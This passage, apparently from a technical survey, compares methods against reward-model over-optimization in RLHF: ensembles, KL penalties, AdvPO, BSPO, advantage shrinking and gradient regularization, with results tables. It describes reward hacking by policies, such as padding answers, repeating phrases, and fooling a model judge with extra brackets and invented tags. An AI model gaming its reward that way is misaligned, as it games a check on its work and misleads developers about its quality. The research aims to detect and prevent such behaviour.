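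### Measuring distance from the data

Another reply is to supplement disagreement with a direct measure of how far a response lies from the training comparisons. The clearest recent support comes from a neighbouring field, where *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) examines five copies of a network that predicts what will happen after an agent acts. The copies' disagreement ranked their errors well when the actions resembled those of a policy carrying out its task (correlation 0.678), but hardly at all when the actions were random (0.027). Combining disagreement with a score for closeness to the training data ranked the errors better than disagreement alone. Reward models may behave differently, but Eisenstein and colleagues expected this pattern from them.

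Distance from the reward model's training data and ensemble disagreement can also rank policies in opposite orders. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) measured how far each response was from the center of the training data in the reward model's internal representation. Policies trained by DPO with a higher β wrote responses closer to the training data, but the reward-model ensemble disagreed more about them. The paper attributes this to the narrower range of responses that these policies wrote. A penalty on distance would favor the high-β policies, while a penalty on disagreement would count against them, so a developer who adds the two together has to decide which to trust more.

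*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) replaces the ensemble with a single reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response, and uses the width of that range to stabilize GRPO. It calibrates the ranges with conformal prediction, which measures how often the true value falls outside the range on held-out data and widens the range until this is rare enough. This gives a formal guarantee that ensembles lack, but the guarantee generally requires new responses to resemble the held-out ones, and the policy's responses move away from them during training.

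### A check from outside the ensemble

The scores alone can't reveal a shared error, so the most direct remedy is independent information about quality. Rentschler and Roberts obtained it by including the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt for some of the training problems. Accuracy stayed stable through the same long training that had caused the collapse when they included answers for 10% of the problems, and it declined only slightly when they included answers for 1%.

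The logarithmic reward may help explain why so few known answers were enough. Suppose a hack raises the evaluator's probability of "Yes" from 95% to 99%, which earns 0.04 points. If the evaluator is given the correct answer and lowers the probability to 0.1%, the policy loses 6.9 points. If 1% of problems have known answers, the average loss across all problems is 0.07 points, more than the hack gains. A reward with a limited range would need more problems with known answers. The method also depends on having such problems, and a policy could in principle learn to recognize them if they differed from the rest.

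Open-ended writing has no answer key, so a developer would have to use human judgments or another model as the check. Afrin and Shihab show how to correct for noise in such a check by using a second one. The developer estimates each reward model's errors separately against each check. If the two checks' errors are independent, the covariance between the two sets of estimates contains only the reward models' own errors. In a simulation where the true error variance of the ensemble's mean was 0.625, one noisy check gave an estimate of 1.63 and two gave 0.62.

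In practice, the checks may not be independent, or even agree. When the team ranked the same responses with two reward models, built on Llama and Mistral, the rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where developers most need the checks. The method also needs a lot of data. On the mathematics problems, the team tried to use 80 pairs of checked answers to guarantee the quality of the selected answer. The guarantee was too weak to be useful in all 855 combinations of reward models, rules and numbers of candidates, and the team estimates that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs.

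## Experiments that test both methods together

Ensembles do not correct errors that all their members share, and a KL penalty does little against bad answers that the reference policy already gives often. Each method might still prevent some of the failures that the other misses, but only experiments that vary both can test this. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* contains the best-known experiment of this kind, and several later studies use its cautious ensemble rules as baselines for new methods.

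### Five small reward models and a weak KL penalty

The team followed the design of Gao and colleagues, using open models. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences served as the gold reward model. After fine-tuning on 10,000 example answers, the policy wrote two responses to each of 46,000 instructions, and the gold model's scores determined which was labeled better. The team trained five proxy reward models, each with 44 million parameters, on these comparisons. It also made a second version of the data by flipping 25% of the labels, because human labelers often disagree at about that rate.

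For best-of-n, the team drew up to 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gives a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats by the standard formula. The ensembles combined their scores using the mean, WCO or UWO with λ = 0.5, and all three rules beat the average result of the five single models. The gain in final gold reward was about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones, although the abstract gives 70% as the maximum. WCO and UWO did not over-optimize in this range, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

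These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward model's scale is arbitrary. A rise in gold reward from 0.8 to 1.4 is a 75% gain, but if every score were one point higher, the same rise would be a 33% gain. Win rates avoid this problem, so the table shows how often the ensemble's final answer had a higher gold reward than a single model's answer to the same prompt, with noisy labels and three sizes of reward model.

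| size of each reward model | best-of-n, mean | best-of-n, UWO | PPO, UWO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 59.0% |
| 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% | 63.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 63.1% |

If the difference between two answers' gold rewards is roughly normally distributed, a 58% win rate implies that the average difference is only about a fifth of its standard deviation, so the 75% gain at 44 million parameters corresponds to a modest advantage on individual prompts. Under best-of-n, the ensembles of the largest reward models gained the most, even though each member was nearly as large as the policy. Under PPO, the mean was much weaker, winning 50.8% of comparisons with the smallest reward models, which is no better than chance, and 56.2% with the largest.

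The PPO runs lasted 3,000 steps. Without a KL penalty, WCO and UWO reached a higher final gold reward than the mean or a single model, but their gold reward still fell from its peak. With a KL penalty of β = 0.01, WCO and UWO stopped over-optimizing with no notable loss in performance. A single reward model needed β = 0.2 to stop over-optimizing, and it lost much of the gain in gold reward.

The twentyfold difference in β suggests why the two methods combine well. Gao and colleagues' runs imply that halving β quadruples the KL divergence at which a penalized policy stops. If the ensemble's reward rose as steeply as a single model's, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.01 would let the policy reach 400 times the KL divergence. Since the ensembles did not over-optimize at 0.01, their reward probably rises much less steeply once the policy leaves the training data, so a small penalty is enough to stop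 the policy.

The measured disagreement between the reward models fits this explanation. With clean labels, the variance between the five models almost tripled while a policy trained on their mean, but grew little under UWO. With noisy labels, the variance started much higher, then grew about 2.5-fold under the mean and about 20% under UWO with λ = 0.1. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 reduced the final variance only slightly, so the penalty probably did more than keep the policy away from responses on which the models disagreed.

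For each method, the team chose the KL weight that gave the highest final gold reward, which a developer without a gold model can't measure. For single reward models with noisy labels, they also chose β = 0.01. The policy still over-optimized at that weight, but it ended with a higher gold reward than it did with a penalty strong enough to prevent over-optimization.

The combination also remained effective in two harder tests. With β = 0.01 and noisy labels, the ensembles' gold reward stayed close to its best value when PPO continued to 10,000 steps. The ensembles also kept their advantage with 35% of the labels flipped.

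The printed sample answers are less reassuring. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained against a single reward model repeated that the airport was "a major hub" until it reached the length limit. The policies trained with WCO and UWO gave more varied answers, but these were still long and included invented details. One put the airport 43 miles from the city and the other put it 70 miles east, when it is about 14 miles south. The first also listed the Aquarium of the Pacific, which is in California, as a nearby attraction. The ensemble did not necessarily cause these errors, since a 1.4-billion-parameter policy has little factual knowledge, but the gold reward evidently did not penalize them enough to remove them.

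### Why two teams reached different verdicts

Coste and colleagues concluded that conservative ensembles practically eliminate over-optimization under best-of-n sampling, and that adding a small KL penalty eliminates it under PPO. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Their results differ less than these conclusions suggest. Under PPO, both teams found that ensembles helped most when the KL penalty was weak, and that an ensemble with too little KL penalty could still over-optimize. They disagree about whether any reward hacking remains when an ensemble and a sufficient KL penalty are used together.

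Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what causes the reward errors. In the gold-model experiments, the team flipped labels at random, regardless of what the responses contained. With enough data, such noise does not change which answer is preferred more often. If the gold model always prefers answer A, flipping a quarter of the labels leaves A preferred 75% of the time, and the proxy learns to score A higher by log 3, or about 1.1 points. The harm comes from fitting individual wrong labels. Each training run fits them differently, so the ensemble members disagree and the ensemble can correct the error.

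Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels, which contain a different kind of error. Every reward model learned the labelers' mild preference for longer summaries, so combining the models in an ensemble could not correct it.

The two teams also measured success differently. When the gold model both labels the data and grades the results, any bias in its scores counts as true quality. If it scores padded answers higher, padding raises the gold reward and is not recorded as a reward hack. Eisenstein and colleagues added a judge that had not been trained on the preference data, and they counted lists, copied passages and characters in the responses.

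In the gold-model experiments, the reward models learned from responses that the policy itself had written. A policy that stayed near its reference therefore also stayed near the training data, and under that condition the KL penalty is a fair substitute for a measure of uncertainty. The public preference datasets that Eisenstein and colleagues used contain responses from other language models, so a policy could be close to its reference and still be far from the data.

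Reward-model size does not explain the difference. The ensembles in the gold-model study were made of much smaller reward models, but the ensembles' advantage in best-of-n sampling was greatest at 1.3 billion parameters.

Later evidence from the gold-model design supports Eisenstein and colleagues on length. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* tracked response length while training policies against four-member ensembles. The UWO policy's responses grew to nearly the maximum length, as did those of a policy trained with a single reward model and no KL penalty. WCO and the KL penalty both kept responses shorter. An ensemble that penalizes disagreement can therefore still let a policy exploit length almost to the maximum, even where random differences between the members are supposed to be the main problem.

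### An uncertainty penalty that includes a reference

Zhai and colleagues subtract both a KL penalty and a separate penalty for disagreement among LoRA reward models from the reward. The most informative comparison of their approach with others comes from a competing method. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, replace the ensemble with one reward model and a formula. (They are not the team of Zhang, Chen and colleagues that compared adapters and heads.) Let e be the vector that reaches the reward model's last layer for a response. The uncertainty of that response's reward is

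U = b · √( eᵀ M⁻¹ e ), with M = I + Σ e_i e_iᵀ

where the sum runs over all responses in the preference data, both preferred and rejected, I is the identity matrix, here with its weight set to 1, and b sets the size of the uncertainty. The matrix M⁻¹ needs computing only once, so the method adds almost no work during training.

The formula resembles the Bayesian last layer, but it sums over the responses themselves, whereas the Bayesian version sums over the differences between the two responses in each pair. Suppose that in each of 100 comparisons the preferred response has e = (1, 1) and the rejected one has e = (0, 1). The second entry never differs within a pair, so the comparisons contain no information about its effect on reward. The Bayesian version gives a response with e = (0, 4) a standard deviation of 4, about five times that of a response with e = (4, 0). The formula above gives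 0.40b and 0.56b respectively, so its uncertainty is lower for the response that depends on the untested entry. It measures how familiar a response looks, which makes it more like the KL penalty than like disagreement between reward functions.

Zhang and colleagues' method, AdvPO, then trains the policy against the worst reward weights within the range that b allows. The adversary must choose one set of weights for all responses, whereas WCO and UWO lower the reward of each response separately. Let g be the average e of the policy's responses minus the average e of a set of reference answers, such as the preferred responses in the dataset. The worst choice of weights lowers the policy's lead over the reference answers by

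b · √( gᵀ M⁻¹ g )

Suppose a policy writes two responses, with e = (1, 0) and e = (−1, 0), M is the identity matrix, and the reference answers average zero. Each response has an uncertainty of b, so a per-response penalty averages b. The two vectors cancel in g, so AdvPO's penalty is zero. This is reasonable, because any change in the weights that lowers one response's reward raises the other's by the same amount.

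The penalty is also zero when the policy's responses match the reference answers on average. AdvPO thus penalizes distance from a reference, with more weight on directions that are less familiar to the reward model. It keeps the KL penalty as a separate term.

Zhang and colleagues first tested the uncertainty estimate with gold models of 13 billion parameters and proxies and policies of 7 billion. They removed the KL penalty (β = 0) to provoke over-optimization. On both datasets, the estimate grew with the gap between proxy and gold rewards. On Reddit summaries, the disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models did not grow steadily with this gap, and using five models did not help. PPO over-optimized on both datasets, while AdvPO kept the gold reward high and the KL divergence small even without the penalty.

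They then trained reward models on human preferences, set β = 0.05 and compared the resulting policies in pairs on 200 prompts from Anthropic's assistant dialogues and 100 Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged each pair twice with the order swapped, and three people decided the cases where its two judgments conflicted or it judged a tie. The table shows how often AdvPO won and lost against each alternative. The remaining comparisons were ties.

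| opponent | dialogues, won / lost | Reddit summaries, won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with one reward model | 31% / 20% | 75% / 18% |
| PPO with reference answers | 35.5% / 25% | 55% / 39% |
| the same uncertainty, applied to each response | 36% / 24.5% | 67% / 30% |
| three 3-billion-parameter reward models | 43% / 30.5% | 77% / 20% |
| five LoRA reward models | 65.5% / 19% | 84% / 16% |
| AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5% / 30.5% | 74% / 17% |

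AdvPO beat every other method. On summaries it beat plain PPO and the three-model ensemble by the same margin, 57 points, and on dialogues by almost the same margin. The ensemble, with 9 billion parameters in total, was therefore probably no better than plain PPO, which used a single 7-billion-parameter reward model and the same KL penalty. The LoRA ensemble lost to AdvPO by far more than plain PPO did, so it was probably the worse of the two. Zhang and colleagues implemented the LoRA ensemble in two ways, once with different seeds and once following Zhai and colleagues, and reported the better result. This is still weak evidence against the method because it comes from a rival team's implementation.

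On summaries, good reference answers seem to matter more than the adversary. AdvPO without reference answers and plain PPO both trailed the full method by 57 points. PPO with reference answers trailed by only 16 points, and with 100 prompts a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eight, so the evidence for optimizing against the worst-case reward is weaker.

### Staying within the training data

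*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* measures whether a response lies near the training data by the probability of each token under a model of the preference data, whereas the measures in earlier sections were closeness to the reference policy and distance in the reward model's internal representation. Its method, BSPO, adds a second output to the reward model that predicts the next token in the responses the reward model learned from. During PPO, any token with a predicted probability below 1 in 10,000 counts as unsupported, and the value function assigns it a very low value (−15 in the experiments). Supported tokens incur no penalty, even if the policy makes them much more likely.

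BSPO's rule and a KL penalty treat responses very differently. Suppose a response has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 1% under both the reference policy and the model of the preference data. BSPO would not penalize this response, but a policy that always gave it would have a KL divergence of 921 nats from the reference policy. BSPO lets the policy concentrate on an unusual combination of ordinary words, which helps if that combination is an excellent answer but does harm if it is a reward hack.

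The team checked whether the reward model is less accurate on responses that contain unsupported tokens. In three PPO runs with different random seeds, the reward model picked the better response in 75.9%, 71.6% and 74.8% of pairs whose responses contained only supported tokens. For pairs whose responses contained unsupported tokens, the figures were 58.1%, 62.3% and 59.0%.

In the main experiments, an 8-billion-parameter gold model labelled 30,000 comparisons. The proxies had 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, and the policy was Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned model. The team compared BSPO with PPO with and without a KL penalty, a version of PPO that holds the proxy reward at a fixed threshold, and four-member ensembles using UWO and WCO. BSPO's gold reward rose throughout training and ended highest at all three proxy sizes, while most baselines over-optimized. When the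 team varied the KL coefficient, penalized policies over-optimized at shorter distances from the starting policy than BSPO did.

These results favor BSPO over each method alone, but they don't establish that it beats the two combined, because no baseline is described as an ensemble with a tuned KL penalty. The published training settings also omit the KL weight and λ. BSPO keeps a KL term alongside its support rule, and the team's explanation is that the two are compatible.

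A smaller experiment used a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on the original preference labels, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows how often each policy beat the starting model.

| method | after 79 steps | after 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| WCO | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

WCO avoided most of PPO's decline but hardly improved on the starting model. BSPO kept improving, and after 158 steps it beat WCO in 56.8% of direct comparisons. The test did not include a policy with only a KL penalty, so we don't know whether such a policy would have matched or beaten WCO.

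BSPO requires choosing a probability threshold instead of β. Thresholds between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million worked well, but gold reward rose more slowly at 1 in 1,000 and at 1 in 10 million. The team suggests that the 1 in 1,000 threshold excluded useful tokens and the 1 in 10 million threshold allowed harmful ones.

### Trusting the sign of an update

In GRPO, a response's advantage is its reward minus its group's average, and the sign of the advantage decides whether training makes the response more or less likely. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that hacking often starts when the reward model gets this sign wrong. For each response, they calculate how far the weights of the reward model's last layer would have to move before the sign flipped. Let A be the advantage, h the vector reaching the last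 layer and h̄ the group's average vector. The distance is

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

They multiply each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of the error they want to guard against. This moves the advantage toward zero by ε times the response's distance from the group's average.

Suppose ε = 0.2. A response with an advantage of 0.5 and a distance of 1 keeps an advantage of 0.3. A response with an advantage of 0.2 and a distance of 2 ends up at −0.2, so training makes it less likely. Ono and colleagues deliberately leave out a floor at zero, so the method reverses the least reliable updates. They choose ε from the spread of Δ in each batch, so a developer sets the fraction of responses to distrust rather than an amount of reward error.

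The method needs only the reward model's last-layer weights and the current batch. It doesn't need a second reward model or, unlike AdvPO, access to the reward model's training data. But it detects only errors that a small change in the last layer would correct. If the reward model gives a padded answer a large advantage and the answer's representation is close to the group's average, Δ is large, and the method treats the mistaken score as reliable.

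Ono and colleagues tested their method on Reddit summaries and on AlpacaFarm, the instruction dataset from the earlier gold-model study, using Pythia and Qwen2.5 models and a gold model as the judge. The baselines were a standard variant of GRPO, UWO with an ensemble, BSPO and AdvPO. Their method had the highest win rate in most settings, which adds to the pattern of methods with one reward model beating the ensemble. None of the baselines isolates the KL penalty, so the result is stronger evidence about ensembles than about the penalty or the combination.

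### Replacing the penalty with flatter solutions

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, address the KL penalty more directly and leave ensembles out of their main comparisons. They suggest that many hacks sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward. For example, a response with strange formatting may get a high score while almost identical responses do not. If the proxy scores two very similar responses far apart, but their true rewards must be close, at least one of the scores is wrong.

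The proxy reward model's error on the policy's own responses has a provable lower bound. Suppose that, for a fraction p of the pairs a policy writes, the two responses are similar enough that their true rewards differ by at most 1, yet the proxy scores them more than 3 points apart. The proxy's loss on the policy's responses then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least 2 × (0.953 − 0.731)² × p, where 0.953 and 0.731 are the preference probabilities for score gaps of 3 and 1. With p = 10%, this is about 0.01 nats. The proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, which does not describe a language model, so the evidence for using the method on language models has to come from experiments.

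Gradient regularization subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the training gradient from the objective. This favors solutions where small changes to the policy's parameters barely change the reward. To estimate the penalty's effect on the update, the training code computes the gradient, takes a small step along it, computes the gradient again and uses the difference. In the team's mathematics runs, this increased the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

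The team also tested reference resets, which keep the KL penalty but replace the reference with the current policy at regular intervals. If training finds the best penalized policy at each stage, every stage multiplies the probabilities by e^(r/β), and after i stages the total factor is e^(ir/β). A single penalty of β/i toward the original reference would produce the same final policy. If only the best policy mattered, resets would therefore be the same as a weaker penalty.

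In training on Reddit summaries with an 8-billion-parameter gold model, a 1-billion-parameter policy with resets beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time, compared with 62.2% for a fixed KL penalty, and no fixed β matched the resets. Resets also did clearly better than a fixed penalty with two of the other three policies, and the two methods tied at about 82% with the remaining one. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to the later part of each stage, when the reward has stopped rising, the gradient shrinks, and the reward model's loss on the policy's responses falls with it.

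The next table compares the methods on AlpacaFarm and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The AlpacaFarm figures are the share of the policy's answers that GPT-4.1 Nano preferred to reference answers. The GSM8K figures are accuracy on test problems, with the training reward coming from either a language model that graded the solution or a program that checked the answer and its format.

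| task and policy size | before training | no penalty | KL penalty | resets | gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, model as judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | not reported | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, model as judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | not reported | 67.8% |
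| GSM8K, program as judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | not reported | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, program as judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | not reported | 75.7% |

Gradient regularization did best in every row. The table also compares the same training with and without the KL penalty, a comparison that recipes such as DAPO left out. The penalty helped every time a reward model or a language model supplied the reward. With the 1.5-billion-parameter policy and a model as judge, training reached 55.5% with the penalty and collapsed to 1.9% without it, because the unpenalized policy learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented tags. When a program checked the answers, the penalty lowered the smaller policy's score by 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger one.

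On AlpacaFarm, the team ran a grid search over the strength of each regularizer at each model size, so the KL penalty was tuned as thoroughly as the others. Gradient regularization had the largest advantage when the reward model was poor. For the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, resets did slightly better than gradient regularization with the most accurate of three reward models.

Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method, gradient regularization, may favor a reward peak that is flat but wrong. A bias toward length is a plausible example, because it raises the reward gradually over a wide range of responses. The method may then fail on the same errors as an ensemble, although the team did not observe this.

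### How much the comparisons can show

Most of these experiments use an automated judge that is not fully independent of the reward it is supposed to check. In the gold-model studies, the same model labels the training data and grades the final answers. On AlpacaFarm, Ackermann and colleagues used GPT-4.1 Nano for both jobs. This design measures how well a method protects a policy from differences between the proxy reward and the teacher that labeled its training data, but not from the teacher's own errors. The results of Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the teacher's errors are the ones that remain.

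Only the AdvPO study uses human judgments, to decide cases that GPT-4 could not. Its samples are also small. On the dialogues, AdvPO won 62 comparisons against PPO and lost 40, and a gap this large would occur by chance roughly one time in thirty. The version with a separate penalty for each response won 67 and lost 54, a gap that would occur by chance about one time in four.

The policies were small too. Coste and coauthors, who ran the first gold-model study of ensembles, trained a policy with 1.4 billion parameters. Ackermann and colleagues trained policies of up to 3 billion, and the AdvPO and BSPO teams used 7 billion. Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy reached its peak gold reward at nearly the same KL divergence as a smaller one, which is mildly encouraging, but they compared only two sizes. A more capable policy might also find hacks that these policies did not.

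Unequal tuning favors the newer methods in some comparisons. Zhang and colleagues kept the KL weight at 0.05 but chose AdvPO's uncertainty bound from four values. They also selected the final policies by different rules. For PPO, they took the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward on held-out prompts, which tends to pick a policy that has already over-optimized. For AdvPO, they looked for a high reward without a continuing rise in uncertainty. A developer could apply the second rule to PPO as well, since the uncertainty estimate works with any reward model. Part of AdvPO's lead may therefore come from the difference in selection rules.

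Comparisons that ignore compute favor ensembles. Five reward models need five times the memory and scoring work of one, so a single model of the same total size would be a fairer baseline. The available evidence favors the larger model. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, one 3-billion-parameter reward model beat five 220-million-parameter models, and in the AdvPO study, three 3-billion-parameter models seem to have done no better than one 7-billion-parameter model. However, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* argues that a larger reward model requires more pretraining, while an ensemble needs only more fine-tuning, and that the gains from size and from ensembling add up.

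The extra compute matters more when the reward models are large relative to the policy. Five reward models of 44 million parameters each add 220 million parameters to a policy of 1.4 billion, or about 16%. If each reward model is as large as the policy, the five add five times its size. In that case memory is likely to be a bigger obstacle than speed, because scoring a response takes much less time than generating it.

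The result of a comparison can also depend on when in training the methods are compared. A cautious reward or a KL penalty slows the policy's change, so after a fixed number of steps the policy may look safer only because it has moved less. With 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, the policy changed so slowly that the ensembles' advantage became clear only after 6,000 steps of PPO, and 3,000 were too few. Ackermann and colleagues stopped their AlpacaFarm runs early, based on the win rate during training, so their table compares the best point each method reached. That comparison is relevant to a developer who can run regular human evaluations, but without them the result at the end of a run matters more.

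Plotting gold reward against KL divergence can distinguish a better policy from one that has only changed more slowly, but only if KL divergence is measured on the same scale. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* estimated PPO's divergence as half the average squared logarithm of the probability ratio, which is close to the KL divergence only when the two policies are similar. If it applied this estimate to whole responses, a response that had become e^17 times as likely would count as about 145, not 17. Readers can compare methods within the paper's PPO plots, which extend to 150 on this scale, but can't compare those plots with the best-of-n results or the curves of Gao and colleagues.

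The 10,000-step run is the best evidence that combining an ensemble with a weak KL penalty keeps working over long training, but it does not show how a fully trained policy would behave. At β = 0.01, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward multiplies the reference policy's odds of one response over another by e^100, or about 10^43, for each extra point of reward. If all five reward models overrated a response by one point, the KL penalty could keep that policy from favoring it only if the reference policy almost never produced it. The curve therefore stayed stable either because no such response existed for these reward models or because PPO did not find one in 10,000 steps.
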